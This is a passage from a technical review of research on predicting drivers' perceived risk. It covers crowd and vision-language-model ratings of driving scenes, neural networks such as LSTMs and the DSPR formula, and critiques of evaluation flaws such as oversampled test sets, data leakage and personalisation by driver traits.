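It is also unclear whether the network could run in a car without changes. He and colleagues describe the five-second averages as covering the past in one place and as centred on the present moment in another. If they are centred, the network used data from the following two and a half seconds, which a car would not yet have.

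To test transfer, the researchers trained on three of the four event types and tested on the fourth. They repeated this after adding ten events of the fourth type to the training data.

| Type left out | Median error, no examples | Median error, ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Vehicle merges and brakes | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Vehicle moves across from next lane | 0.55 | 0.41 |
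| Automated car merges | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The median error in the ordinary test was 0.45, so the network performed fairly well on an unfamiliar type of event. But all four types come from the same simulation software and use the same few motorway manoeuvres. A city street with pedestrians and parked cars would be a much harder test.

He and colleagues also used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each input contributed to the network's output. They grouped the inputs into conflict cues, such as closing speed, acceleration and the braking needed, and stability cues, such as gaps and the vehicles' own speeds. At medium risk, conflict cues made up 43 per cent of the total contribution when the curve was steady and 58 per cent when it was rising. When it was falling, stability cues regained some of their share.

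The Shapley values describe the network rather than the viewers. The pattern could mean that people react to closing speed as danger builds and then watch the gap until they feel safe again. But a network could show the same pattern whatever viewers were paying attention to, because the curve rises when the script makes someone brake or change lanes, which is also when accelerations and closing speeds change most.

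### The average viewer and the person driving

With hundreds of ratings per scene, these studies can show precisely which scenes people find riskier on average. Predicting one person's rating is much harder. The network's error of 0.51 is measured against a group curve, whereas PCAD's errors of more than two points in the previous section were measured against individual ratings, so the two figures can't be compared. The network would do far worse than 0.51 against individual ratings.

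One person's rating is a noisy measurement. De Winter and colleagues asked each person to rate a photograph only once, so they can't tell a lasting difference between two people from a mistake in moving the slider. They point out that this makes it hard to establish a particular driver's risk score, which a personalised system would need. Average ratings differed somewhat between countries, though people in different countries mostly agreed on which photographs were riskier.

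Unlike drivers, viewers at home can't brake, don't feel the car slow down and won't be hurt if it crashes. A driver who has chosen to follow closely may also feel more in control than a viewer who sees the same gap. He et al. therefore trust the ratings more for how risk rises and falls within an event than for its absolute level. Warning thresholds depend on the absolute level, so engineers would have to recalibrate them using people in moving cars.

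### Vision-language models as raters

If a reliable average requires a large crowd, asking an AI system to imitate the crowd is cheaper than recruiting one. Driessen, Dodou and colleagues tried this on the same 210 photographs in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* (2024). GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023, was an early vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text).

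When the researchers submitted one photograph at a time and asked for a risk score from 0 to 100, GPT-4V returned a score of 20 in 74 per cent of cases. Even after they averaged 211 answers per photograph, the correlation with the human ratings was only 0.38. Results improved when they submitted four photographs together and kept only the differences between the four scores. They repeated this with random sets of photographs and 24 differently worded questions, then combined the answers into one score per photograph. The correlation between these scores and the average human ratings was 0.78.

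The study's main figure of 0.83 comes from a regression that adds the number of people, the box size and the car's speed to GPT-4V's score. Those three inputs alone reach 0.75. The human averages are so reliable that random error in the ratings explains very little of the remaining gap between predicted and human ratings, so people agreed about something in these photographs that neither GPT-4V nor the object detector captured.

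The wording of the question made a large difference. Asking how confident a driver would feel gave a correlation of −0.76, asking about risk directly gave 0.70, and asking about risk to pedestrians gave only 0.13. Driessen and colleagues suggest that people who rate "risk" may be judging something closer to stress, comfort or confidence, which would fit Fuller's view that risk and task difficulty feel much the same. The evidence for this is indirect because the researchers varied the question only for GPT-4V. The gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is also small.

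The method would also be awkward to use in a car. GPT-4V needed other photographs for comparison, so a scene's score depended partly on which photographs were shown with it, but a car has to score the road ahead without them. One batch of 11,471 prompts took 1.8 hours and cost $287.

GPT-4V is now several generations old, and current models would probably come closer to the human average, but newer tests mostly measure something else. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with two human raters on 200 dashcam images, many from rural roads in Japan. It asked about particular features of each scene, not for a risk score. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 54 per cent of traffic-density labels, 22 per cent of labels for visibility at junctions and 87 per cent of stop-sign labels. Written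 examples raised these figures to as much as 68, 57 and 90 per cent.

Visibility had three labels, so 22 per cent is worse than guessing. Judging visibility means working out what a wall or hedge might be hiding, which a driver also needs to do before feeling that a junction is risky. The large gain from examples suggests that GPT-4o's labels were partly based on a different standard from the raters', which a better prompt can correct.

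*NuRisk* (2025) tests how well Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and five other models rate the risk level of each road user separately. Separate ratings are better suited to a warning system, because an alert is more useful if it identifies the hazard. The study also adds physics-based information to the prompts and trains a smaller model on driving scenes, to see whether these changes overcome the shortcomings of general-purpose models.

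Some newer benchmarks rely on very few people. *Drive-P2D* (2026) contains 1,295 images with risk scores from 1 to 5, each the average of two annotators' ratings. If the two annotators agreed no better than de Winter and colleagues' raters, the scores would be mostly noise. The annotators followed written rules, which should improve agreement, but a model's result on this benchmark still measures agreement with only two people. The first human participants in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) were three specialists: a researcher in autonomous systems, a graduate student in computer vision and an automotive engineer.

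Different models also use the risk scale differently. In *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026), several models rated the same situations near people, with the same instructions. The model that also received images gave higher average risk levels than the text-only models and put more situations in the high-risk category. Two models could therefore rank scenes in the same order but trigger different numbers of alerts at the same threshold, so a carmaker that switched models would have to set the threshold again.

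## Neural networks trained on small panels watching driving video

The crowd studies collected one rating per photograph or six-second clip. A car that monitors risk continuously needs a new score several times a second. To train a network to produce these scores, researchers have asked people to keep rating the risk while a video plays. This takes a laboratory and a lot of each person's time, so the panels are small. Yang and colleagues recruited 42 people, and Huang and colleagues recruited 20.

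A smaller panel gives a less reliable average rating. If these raters agreed no better than de Winter and colleagues' crowd workers, the Spearman–Brown formula would give the average of 42 ratings a reliability of 0.86, and the average of 20 only 0.75. The real figures are probably higher, at least for Huang and colleagues, who trained every rater on the rating criteria first. But their panel was also narrow, with 15 men and 5 women, all with Chinese licences, who had been driving for four and a half years on average.

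### Earlier networks for individual drivers

Researchers had used LSTMs in this field several years earlier. Ping, Sheng and colleagues measured how much risk drivers from different groups perceived on a two-lane city road in *Modeling Driver Risk Perception on City Roads Using Deep Learning* (2018). One deep network condensed the surroundings into a set of features. An LSTM then used traffic conditions and how the driver was operating the car to estimate the risk that individual driver felt.

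Four years later, in *An enhanced driver's risk perception modeling based on gate recurrent unit network* (2022), Ping, Ding and colleagues had drivers watch videos of real roads and rate the risk continuously with computer buttons. One network labelled every part of each image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on (semantic segmentation). A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, then learned how a driver's ratings depended on the changing scene. It predicted individual drivers' ratings better than traditional machine-learning methods.

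Modelling each driver separately preserves the differences between drivers that averaging removes, but each new owner of a car would have to rate a lot of video before the system could predict the risk they perceive. Yang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, all at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, instead train on ratings from a whole panel.

### From a list of road users to a score

Yang and colleagues showed raters 1,460 seconds (about 24 minutes) of recorded driving from nuPlan on three screens. Raters pressed keys from 0 to 4 as they watched. The network's inputs describe the car's motion and its surroundings. The researchers also grouped the raters by personal traits.

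The network needs an input of fixed length, but a street may contain five road users at one moment and thirty at the next. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate a PODAR value for each of four directions around the car, which gives the network four numbers however many road users there are. Chen and colleagues' original formula kept only the largest value among all road users, so a cyclist on the left had no effect on the result if a lorry ahead had a higher value. Calculating each direction separately fixes this by including both.

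The largest value still doesn't show whether there is one pedestrian on the right or ten. For this or a similar reason, Yang and colleagues add weighted counts of the road users, which the network can use to distinguish a crowded street from an almost empty one with a single dangerous car.

An LSTM reads these inputs as a sequence, and the network also uses cross-attention, a method for letting one set of features determine how much each item in another set matters. The network converts each item in the first set into a list of numbers called a query. It converts each item in the second set into two lists, a key and a value. It then calculates

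match = (query · key) / √(length of the lists)

weight of an item = exp(its match) / sum of exp(match) over all items

output = sum of weight × value over all items

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Training adjusts how the network produces the queries, keys and values, so it learns which combinations are useful.

Suppose the query comes from the car's own motion, and the four items are the directions around it. When the car is turning left, the matches might be 2 for the left, 1 for the front and 0 for the right and rear. The weights are then 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the output mostly reflects the left side. If the car straightens up and accelerates, the query changes, and the front might get most of the weight. An LSTM without attention can learn these combinations too, but only through the gates that also control its memory.

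### An AUC of 0.895

The full network reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.809 for a plain LSTM, so it ranks pairs of moments in the wrong order a little over half as often as the LSTM. This is a big improvement if the test was sound.

When Yang and colleagues tested the features individually, only the car's acceleration and the PODAR values for the front, left and right were significant (*p* < 0.05). The weighted counts were not, which is surprising because the number of people was one of the two inputs that de Winter and colleagues took from their photographs. Perhaps the PODAR values already contain most of this information, since a street with more people has more candidates for the largest value.

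The low *p*-values that Yang and colleagues report are too small if they counted every moment as a separate data point. Tests of this type usually assume that data points are independent, but a rating is nearly always the same as the rating a tenth of a second later. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, simulated comparisons of two equally good models on overlapping stretches of a time series, ignoring the overlap. A test that should find a false difference 5 per cent of the time found one 16.9 per cent of the time when neighbouring stretches shared three quarters of their data. The rate was 72.4 per cent when the test was used to judge which model would do better for new people.

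Acceleration is the feature that matters most for warnings. Like speed in the photographs, it may partly reflect the recorded driver's own judgement. If that driver braked for something the viewers also found risky, a network can learn that braking goes with high ratings. In a car with a human driver, the score would then rise after the driver had reacted, too late for an alert to help. Yang and colleagues could check for this by removing acceleration from the inputs and measuring how much later the score rises.

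### The DSPR formula

Huang and colleagues published their study a month later and replaced PODAR with a formula of their own, called DSPR (driver's subjective perceived risk). They start from the idea that drivers have limited attention. A road user counts fully only if it will enter a rectangular zone around the car within the next four seconds. There are two such zones, and both get longer as the car speeds up:

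length of outer zone = 2 × (4.8 + 2.4 × speed)

length of inner zone = 2 × (4.8 + 1.2 × speed)

The value 4.8 is the length of the car in metres, and 2.4 and 1.2 are time headways in seconds. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the outer zone is 105.6 metres long and the inner zone is 57.6 metres long. Their widths stay at 10 and 4 metres, because drivers need far more room ahead at high speed but hardly any more at the sides.

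For each road user that enters a zone, the formula multiplies four terms:

risk = time discount × distance discount × direction weight × energy

The time discount is 4 / (4 + *t*), where *t* is the number of seconds until the road user enters the zone. It is 1 for a road user already in the zone and 0.5 for one that will enter in four seconds. PODAR's exponential discount is much steeper and, with the round values used earlier for the van, leaves less than 2 per cent of the risk at four seconds.

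For a road user straight ahead, the distance discount is the reach of the inner zone divided by the road user's distance, and it applies twice if the road user will enter only the outer zone. Huang and colleagues do not say whether "reach" means the zone's whole length or only the half in front of the car. The example below uses the half, 28.8 metres, because the whole length would make the discount larger than 1 for anything nearer than 57.6 metres.

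The direction weight represents where drivers look. It is 2.5 straight ahead, changes little up to about 30 degrees to the side, and falls to 0.5 at 90 degrees. According to the description, it rises slightly behind the car because of the mirror, but the printed formula jumps from 0.5 to 3.3 at 90 degrees, which is probably a misprint.

Energy works much as it does in PODAR. For a road user that is getting closer, it is

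energy = ½*m* × (0.88 × closing speed + 0.12 × sum of speeds) × 0.12 × (relative speed + sum of speeds)

Here *m* is a weight chosen for the model, not a mass. It is 5 for a vehicle and 10 for a pedestrian, so the formula gives a pedestrian twice the risk of a vehicle moving in the same way. If a road user won't enter either zone, the formula drops both discounts and uses only a small background energy that depends on the car's own speed.

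The table shows the result for a car travelling at 20 metres per second with another vehicle straight ahead. Distances are measured from the centre of the car. In the first row, *t* is the 2.24 seconds until the other vehicle enters the inner zone.

| Vehicle ahead | Time discount | Distance discount | Direction weight | Energy | DSPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m away, doing 15 m/s | 0.64 | 0.72 | 2.5 | 103.2 | 119 |
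| 40 m away, doing 20 m/s | 1 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 75 |
| 100 m away, doing 20 m/s | none | none | 2.5 | 14.4 | 36 |

Steady following gets a substantial score here, unlike with inverse TTC. The last row is less convincing because a vehicle that stays 100 metres ahead still contributes 36, nearly a third of the score for the vehicle the car is closing in on. It would contribute the same at 200 metres.

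This may not matter much. Huang and colleagues write that the relative sizes of the DSPR values matter more than the absolute ones, because a network processes them afterwards. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they give the network a separate value for every tracked road user at ten moments within one second. A convolutional layer detects combinations of values within each time step. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the time steps forwards and backwards. A car could do this too, because the whole second is already in the past. Finally, an attention layer picks out the features whose changes over that second matter most.

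The network has some information the raters lacked. The raters' screens showed the view ahead, to the front left and right, and in the mirrors, but deliberately left out the driver's blind spots. The network's list of tracked vehicles covers the nearest ones in every direction, so it includes cars in the blind spots that no rater could have reacted to.

The rating method may also affect the timing. The video played only while the viewer held down a rating key, so viewers could stop it by letting go. Huang and colleagues asked them to switch keys quickly, but a viewer who paused to think had more time than a driver would have.

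### Training on the moments people agreed about

The 113 clips last an hour and 14 minutes altogether and produced 4,446 labels, or about one per second. Huang and colleagues considered many of these labels unreliable because the raters disagreed. They used a semi-supervised method, which means training on a small set of labelled examples and a larger set of unlabelled ones:

1. Put about 70 per cent of the data in a training set and the rest in a test set.
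2. Keep a label only if enough of the raters chose the same level at that moment. Treat all other moments as unlabelled.
3. Train a network on the moments that remain.
4. Let this network predict the missing labels in the training set, and accept those predictions in which it has high confidence. These are called pseudo-labels.
5. Train again on the agreed labels and the pseudo-labels together, and repeat. After five rounds, discard whatever is still unlabelled and train the final network.

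Suppose 14 of the 20 raters choose level 2 for a moment in the video and the other six choose level 3. Level 2 requires 75 per cent agreement, or 15 raters, so this moment loses its label. If the first network confidently predicts level 3, the moment goes back into the training set labelled as 3, even though most raters chose level 2.

Twenty people rated each of the "unlabelled" examples here, but the researchers set the ratings aside because they differed. In most semi-supervised learning, unlabelled examples are ones nobody has looked at, because labelling is expensive. The method treats all the disagreement between raters as error. Some of it is noise, such as pressing a key late, but some must reflect real differences in how risky people find the same gap.

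Each level had a different threshold, and very few moments passed it except at the bottom of the scale. Because raters seldom used levels 4 and 5, Huang and colleagues merged them.

| Level | Labels in total | Raters who had to agree (of 20) | Agreed labels for training | Agreed labels for testing | Test labels after oversampling | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no risk) | 1,403 | 18 | 477 | 184 | 184 | 1.00 |
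| 2 (almost no risk) | 2,013 | 15 | 35 | 17 | 184 | 0.91 |
| 3 (slight risk) | 915 | 13 | 36 | 11 | 184 | 0.86 |
| 4 and 5 (risk, high risk) | 115 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 184 | 0.75 |

The filter kept less than 3 per cent of the moments labelled level 2, the most common label, but 47 per cent of those labelled level 1. It removed most of the middle of the scale, where a warning threshold would probably lie.

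### Why 67.79 and 87.91 per cent are not comparable

Huang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 67.79 per cent with ordinary supervised training to 87.91 per cent with the semi-supervised strategy, and they credit the strategy with the 20.12-point improvement. But they measured the first figure on the whole test set and the second only on the part where the raters agreed, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the training method.

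The second test set is much easier. The original test set was about 30 per cent of 4,446 labels, or 1,334, so the 218 agreed labels are roughly a sixth of it. A network that is right on about 90 per cent of the agreed moments and 63 per cent of the disputed ones would score 67 per cent on the full test set and 90 per cent on the filtered one, without any change to its training. This difference could explain most or all of the reported improvement. To find out, Huang and colleagues would have to test both networks on both sets, which would give four figures instead of two.

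Oversampling changes the second figure further. The researchers used SMOTE-NC, a standard technique that creates artificial examples of rare classes by picking a random point between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours from the same class. If one moment has a DSPR value of 100 for the vehicle ahead and its neighbour has 140, the artificial moment might get 110. For categorical inputs, such as road type, it uses the most common category among the neighbours.

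Adding artificial examples of rare classes to a training set is ordinary practice, because it stops the network from ignoring those classes. Huang and colleagues also added them to the test set, until each of the four levels had 184 examples. Of the 736 test examples, 518 are artificial. *Better Security Bug Report Classification via Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), which used the same family of techniques to sort software bug reports, calls doing this to a test set bad practice and argues that researchers should test on data with the classes in their natural proportions.

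The top level has six real cases and 178 artificial ones made from them. A recall of 0.75 on these 184 examples is less precise than it would be on 184 independent ones, because it depends on only six moments, which may not come from six different clips. If a network recognises four of six independent cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 22 to 96 per cent. Each level makes up a quarter of the test, so each of the six moments, with the artificial cases made from it, accounts for about four percentage points of overall accuracy.

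The mix of risk levels in the test set can by itself change the accuracy by ten points. If the recalls in the table held for the real moments, the same network would score 98 per cent on the 218 agreed labels in their original proportions. But 184 of those labels are level 1, so a program that always answered "no risk" would score 84 per cent. The same program would score 25 per cent on the balanced test. On the full, unfiltered data, the best constant answer would be level 2, which would score about 45 per cent. An accuracy of 87.91 per cent is therefore well above chance, but it can't be compared directly with results from the other test set.

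Huang and colleagues seem to have split their data before oversampling the training and test sets separately. The two sets grew to different sizes, 477 and 184 examples per level, each matching its own largest class. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that if oversampling comes before the split, some artificial training examples are blends of real test examples, so the network has partly seen the answers. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports that more than 20 studies predicting premature birth had near-perfect scores that collapsed when other researchers split the data first.

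Their comparison between formulas is fairer than the headline, because all the formulas went through the same training and the same test.

| Formula feeding the network | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse TTC | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.898 |
| Driving Safety Field | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.910 |
| PODAR | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.932 |
| DSPR | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.973 |

DSPR is best on every measure, while the order of PODAR and the Driving Safety Field depends on the measure. Inverse TTC ranks moments fairly well for such a simple quantity but is poor at assigning the right level. Its 0.898 and the 0.895 from Yang and colleagues' network come from different labels, and Huang and colleagues' test leaves out the hard cases, so the two figures don't show whether the network adds anything.

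Huang and colleagues also compared four versions of the network, whose accuracy ranged from 73 to 88 per cent. All four recognised every level 1 example, so their recall differed only on levels 2 to 4, which contain 34 real moments in total. In the top level, adding the convolutional layer and the bidirectional LSTM to the attention-based version raised recall from 0.58 to 0.75. Recognising just one more of that level's six real moments, along with the artificial examples made from it, would raise recall by about the same amount. The more complex network may well be better, but this test is too small to show it.

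### Neighbouring moments in the training and test sets

Yang and colleagues do not describe how they split their data into training and test sets. Huang and colleagues give the ratio but do not say whether they kept each clip entirely in one set. How the data were split could matter more than anything in the design of the networks.

With a random 70 to 30 split, 91 per cent of test seconds in the middle of a clip have at least one adjacent second in the training set. If the rating did not change between the two, the network only has to repeat the rating it was trained on for that adjacent second.

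The problem gets worse if the inputs overlap. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, give the share of data that two consecutive inputs have in common:

overlap = (*L* − *s*) / *L*

*L* is the length of each input and *s* is the step between consecutive inputs. Ten-sample inputs that advance one sample at a time overlap by 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues' inputs probably don't overlap, since each covers one second and there is about one label per second. But traffic doesn't change completely from one second to the next, and Shi and colleagues found that neighbouring stretches of sensor data were related even when they didn't overlap.

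Nobody has measured how much this inflates the scores of perceived-risk networks. In similar tasks the effect ranges from modest to very large. In *TEMPEST*, Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise which of 45 truck drivers was at the wheel from a minute of data such as braking, steering and heart rate. With a random split, every network scored about 99 per cent. When the researchers instead trained on the first 80 per cent of each drive and tested on the rest, one network fell to 33 per cent, another to 57, and their own to 91.

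Platte and colleagues used LSTMs, as the Shanghai studies do, but to locate people in a disused mine from the magnetic readings of their smartphones. Across 112 versions of the network, the median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. Among the 83 versions that did best on the random split, those that ranked higher on it tended to rank lower on new phones and new people. A test that leaks training data can therefore favour the wrong design, which matters for Yang and colleagues because their main result is that one design beats another.

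In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) deliberately leaked test images into an object detector's training data. Working with Volvo Cars, they first trained the detector on five recorded drives and tested it on two others, where it scored 0.486 out of 1 for finding and labelling objects. When they replaced some of the training images with copies of a tenth of the test images, the score rose to 0.595. With all the test images copied, it reached 0.835. These were exact duplicates, so leaking neighbouring frames would presumably inflate the score less.

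The closest parallel may be research on video quality, where networks also learn to reproduce human ratings. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2020) re-examined a method that had let frames from the same video into both the training and validation sets. With that error corrected, the network sorted videos into quality classes with an average accuracy of 46.5 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for always choosing the most common class.

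Yang and colleagues don't report whether they split their moments at random or by clip. If they split at random, 0.895 is best read as an upper limit on how well their network would do on a new street, as Platte and colleagues recommend for every random-split result. The advantage over the plain LSTM would also be uncertain, because a network with attention may just be better at recognising scenes it has already seen. If they split by clip, both results are much stronger.

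Keeping training and test data apart is not difficult. He and colleagues held out whole traffic events, though some events were nearly identical. *MultiMental-IAS* (2026), a dataset for recognising drivers' mental states, separates the data more strictly. Its within-person test discards every stretch of data that crosses the boundary between training and test periods, and a second test uses only people absent from the training data. A perceived-risk network that takes account of who is driving would need to pass tests on both new traffic and new people.

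Splitting the data by clip would still leave the Shanghai studies with little to test on. A 30 per cent share of the 113 clips is about 34, however many seconds they contain. Shi and colleagues compared two activity-recognition models using test windows that overlapped by three quarters. This gave nearly four times as many test results as windows without overlap, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. More clips would therefore help much more than more samples per clip.

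### Adding images and text

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond vision*, add inputs that can include details missing from tracked positions and speeds, such as whether the road is wet. Their model is a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers. It takes images of the traffic scene, written descriptions of it, traffic measurements, environmental statistics and the raters' demographics.

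The model converts all of these inputs into tokens, which are lists of numbers in a common format. It then applies attention within each type of input and between types, in both directions. If the description mentions a cyclist, for example, the model can give more weight to the corresponding part of the image, and the image can change how much weight the word "cyclist" gets. Earlier methods extracted features from each type of input separately. Liu and colleagues report that their model predicts perceived risk better than existing models and remains reasonably interpretable.

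Richer inputs also make leakage more dangerous. Positions and speeds change from one second to the next, but a shop sign in the background stays the same while it is in view, so a network can use it to identify the clip. Demographics can similarly identify a participant. A panel of 20 or 42 may include only one woman of 35 with ten years of driving experience, and a network trained on some of her ratings can use those details to predict the others.

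## Whether driver traits improve the prediction

People who watch the same traffic often disagree about how risky it is. Huang and colleagues treated this disagreement as noise, but Yang and colleagues treated part of it as information about the rater. If some drivers reliably feel more risk than others, or feel it in different situations, giving a model information about the driver should improve its predictions of that driver's ratings.

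There are three ways to personalise a model. It can group drivers by traits such as age, gender, experience and driving style. It can keep one formula for everyone and adjust the parameters to each driver. Or it can train on each driver's earlier ratings. Traits are the easiest to collect, because a car's new owner could enter them in a minute, while the other two methods need many responses from each person.

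### Four groups, four networks

Yang and colleagues sorted 40 of their raters into four groups by gender, age, driving experience and driving style, then trained a separate copy of their network for each group. This kind of clustering treats each driver as a point, with one coordinate per trait, and groups drivers whose points are close together. The result depends on how researchers scale the traits. If age is in years and gender is coded as 0 or 1, a ten-year age gap puts two drivers much farther apart than a difference in gender does.

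The mean AUC rose from 0.895 with one network to 0.949 with four, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 10.5 to 5.1 per cent. But Yang and colleagues did not compare their groups with random groups of the same sizes, or test the networks on drivers who had supplied no training data.

Both controls matter because smaller groups can look better even if the traits are irrelevant. Suppose people's ratings of a given moment vary around the overall average with variance σ², and a network learns to output the average of the *k* people in its training data. Then

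expected squared error for those *k* people = σ²(1 − 1/*k*)

expected squared error for a new driver = σ²(1 + 1/*k*)

Splitting one group of 40 drivers into random groups of ten cuts the first error from 0.975σ² to 0.90σ², an apparent improvement of 8 per cent. The second error rises from 1.025σ² to 1.10σ², so predictions for new drivers get 7 per cent worse. The AUC is a different measure, but it could mislead in the same way.

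To test this, the researchers could hold out all of one driver's ratings, assign that driver to a group by traits alone, and measure how well the group's network predicts the held-out ratings. They could repeat this for each of the 40 drivers.

They could also score the single network on each group separately. A pooled test may compare moments across groups, which separate tests never do. If one group mostly gives ratings of 3 and 4 and another mostly gives 1 and 2, these comparisons could raise the AUC even if the networks are no better at ranking moments for a particular driver.

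The sample was also limited to raters with one to six years of driving experience, so the groups don't include newly licensed drivers or those with decades of experience. Driving style is also hard to define. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers typically sort drivers into three to five classes, such as aggressive, moderate and conservative, using measurements of the car's own motion. These classes mostly don't reflect how a driver responds to other road users, which is a large part of what a perceived-risk model has to predict.

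### Traits and average ratings

A study by de Winter and colleagues gives little reason to expect driver traits to have a large effect. The researchers had 1,378 people rate photographs, then correlated each person's average rating with their gender, age, and how far and how often they had driven in the past year. All four correlations were weaker than 0.06, so each trait accounted for less than 0.4 per cent of the variation between people. Random error in single ratings can't explain such weak correlations, because each person's average covered about 100 photographs.

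This does not directly contradict Yang and colleagues, because two drivers can have the same average rating and still disagree about every scene. If one driver gives 4 to a street full of pedestrians and 2 to a close-following van, and another does the reverse, both average 3. A trait that separated them would not correlate with the average rating, but separate networks would still predict their ratings much better than a shared one.

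De Winter and colleagues also compared people who drove less than once a month with people who drove more often. They averaged each group's ratings of each photograph, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.96. Even if the two groups judged scenes identically, random error in the ratings would limit this correlation to about 0.97, based on the Spearman–Brown formula and the earlier estimate of a 0.13 correlation between two single raters. Driving frequency therefore made almost no difference to which photographs people found riskier.

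Yang and colleagues could still be right. Their raters watched video, which shows closing speeds and braking, and drivers may differ more in how they respond to those than in how they respond to a photograph. The groups also combined several traits, including driving style, which the photograph study did not measure. But the photograph study makes a large benefit from age or gender less likely, so the missing controls are more important.

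### Predicting the ratings of new drivers

Lorenz, Hilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Sampling Behavior Does not Explain Risk Perception*, did test their models on unseen drivers. Twenty-seven people watched eight 35-second dashcam clips of Berlin in a virtual-reality headset and turned a knob to rate the risk continuously from 0 to 100. An XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, estimated the ratings from the objects in the scene, the type of road, and the participant's age and frequency of car use.

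The researchers then split the participants by age and car use into a less experienced and a more experienced group, and trained a model for each group. They also trained a model for each participant. The table compares the average error of these models with that of always guessing the average training rating.

| Training data | Test | Model's error | Error of guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
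| Everyone | New person | 19.4 | 25.1 |
| Less experienced group (14 people) | New person from that group | 17.0 | 23.7 |
| More experienced group (13 people) | New person from that group | 22.0 | 25.7 |
| One person | New clip, same person | 19.6 | 21.1 |

Grouping drivers brought no overall gain. Averaged over all 27 participants, the two group models had an error of 19.45, compared with 19.41 for the shared model, although each group model had only about half as much training data. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that grouping can improve predictions for novices, but novices may simply be easier to predict. To find out, the researchers would need the shared model's error on the same 14 novices.

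The shared model already had age and car use among its inputs, so this comparison shows only that training separate models was no better than giving the traits to one model. Traits may still improve the prediction. Yang and colleagues could also try giving the traits to a single network, which would then learn from all 40 drivers.

Age was the most influential input in the shared model, and frequency of car use was also near the top. But an input can strongly affect a model's predictions without making them more accurate. The three age bands and three levels of car use make nine combinations, with an average of three people in each. Lorenz and colleagues warn that the model may have overfitted and that traits may stand in for unmeasured personal differences. Removing age and car use from the inputs and testing again on new people would show whether the traits helped.

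The errors would probably be larger in a car. Before training, the researchers rescaled each participant's ratings to run from 0 to 100. This removed much of the considerable difference in how people used the knob (some had a median rating of zero and others a median near 50). A car could not rescale a new driver's ratings this way because it would not have the driver's lowest and highest ratings in advance.

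Adding data on where people looked didn't help either. It raised the shared model's error slightly, to 19.8. In a one-lane construction zone, most participants looked at the car ahead but still disagreed about the risk. People seem to differ more in how they interpret a scene than in where they look, and an eye-tracking camera can't measure interpretation directly.

### Novice and experienced drivers

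Experience has a clearer effect when the video contains a developing hazard. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, Sun and Hua (2019) showed 40 novices and 35 experienced drivers 24 clips filmed around Dalian, China. On average, the novices had held a licence for nine months and the experienced drivers for nearly 13 years. Participants clicked a mouse when they noticed a hazard, then watched each clip again and rated its risk from 1 to 5.

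Experienced drivers noticed more hazards, responded faster and gave higher risk ratings. The difference between the groups accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for other effects. Men and women did not differ significantly in their ratings or response times.

This may be compatible with the photograph study. De Winter and colleagues asked how much people had driven in the past year, whereas Sun and Hua compared beginners with people who had driven for many years. Every clip in Dalian also contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, while most of the Karlsruhe photographs show ordinary traffic. Anticipating a hazard probably takes more experience than judging that a street is busy.

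However, Sun and Hua cite earlier studies in which novices and experienced drivers gave similar ratings, including one that blacked out the video after a very short time. They suggest that their results may differ because their participants had longer to study each hazard.

Their study can't separate experience from age either. The experienced drivers were 30 to 55 years old and the novices 19 to 27, and across all participants age and experience correlated at 0.88. Ratings were slightly more closely related to age than to experience. A network trained on such a group could rely entirely on either trait and fit almost equally well, but its predictions for a 50-year-old who has just learned to drive would depend on which trait it used.

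The direction of the effect of driving experience also differs between studies. In the Berlin model, frequent car use lowered the predicted risk, while in Dalian more years of driving were associated with higher risk ratings. Frequency and years are different measures of experience, so both results may be right. But a carmaker that used a single "experience" setting could adjust the prediction in the wrong direction.

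Adjusting predictions for driver traits could make warnings less useful, even if the adjustment is accurate. If novices underrate hazards, a model fitted to novices will predict low scores for those hazards, and the scores may not reach the warning threshold. Lorenz and colleagues cite evidence that young drivers crash more often partly because they systematically underestimate risk. A model trained on experienced drivers would predict young drivers' ratings less accurately but might give them better warnings.

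### Differences between countries

In the photograph study, nationality was the only characteristic associated with clearly different average ratings. All participants rated German roads, and de Winter and colleagues report averages for the five countries below.

| Country | Raters | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 95 | 37.8 |
| India | 57 | 34.5 |
| Venezuela | 591 | 32.6 |
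| Russia | 68 | 27.0 |
| Ukraine | 64 | 24.2 |

American ratings averaged nearly 14 points higher than Ukrainian ratings, so a model trained on the American ratings would usually produce more alerts at the same warning threshold. It's unclear from the averages whether Americans felt more at risk or just moved the slider further.

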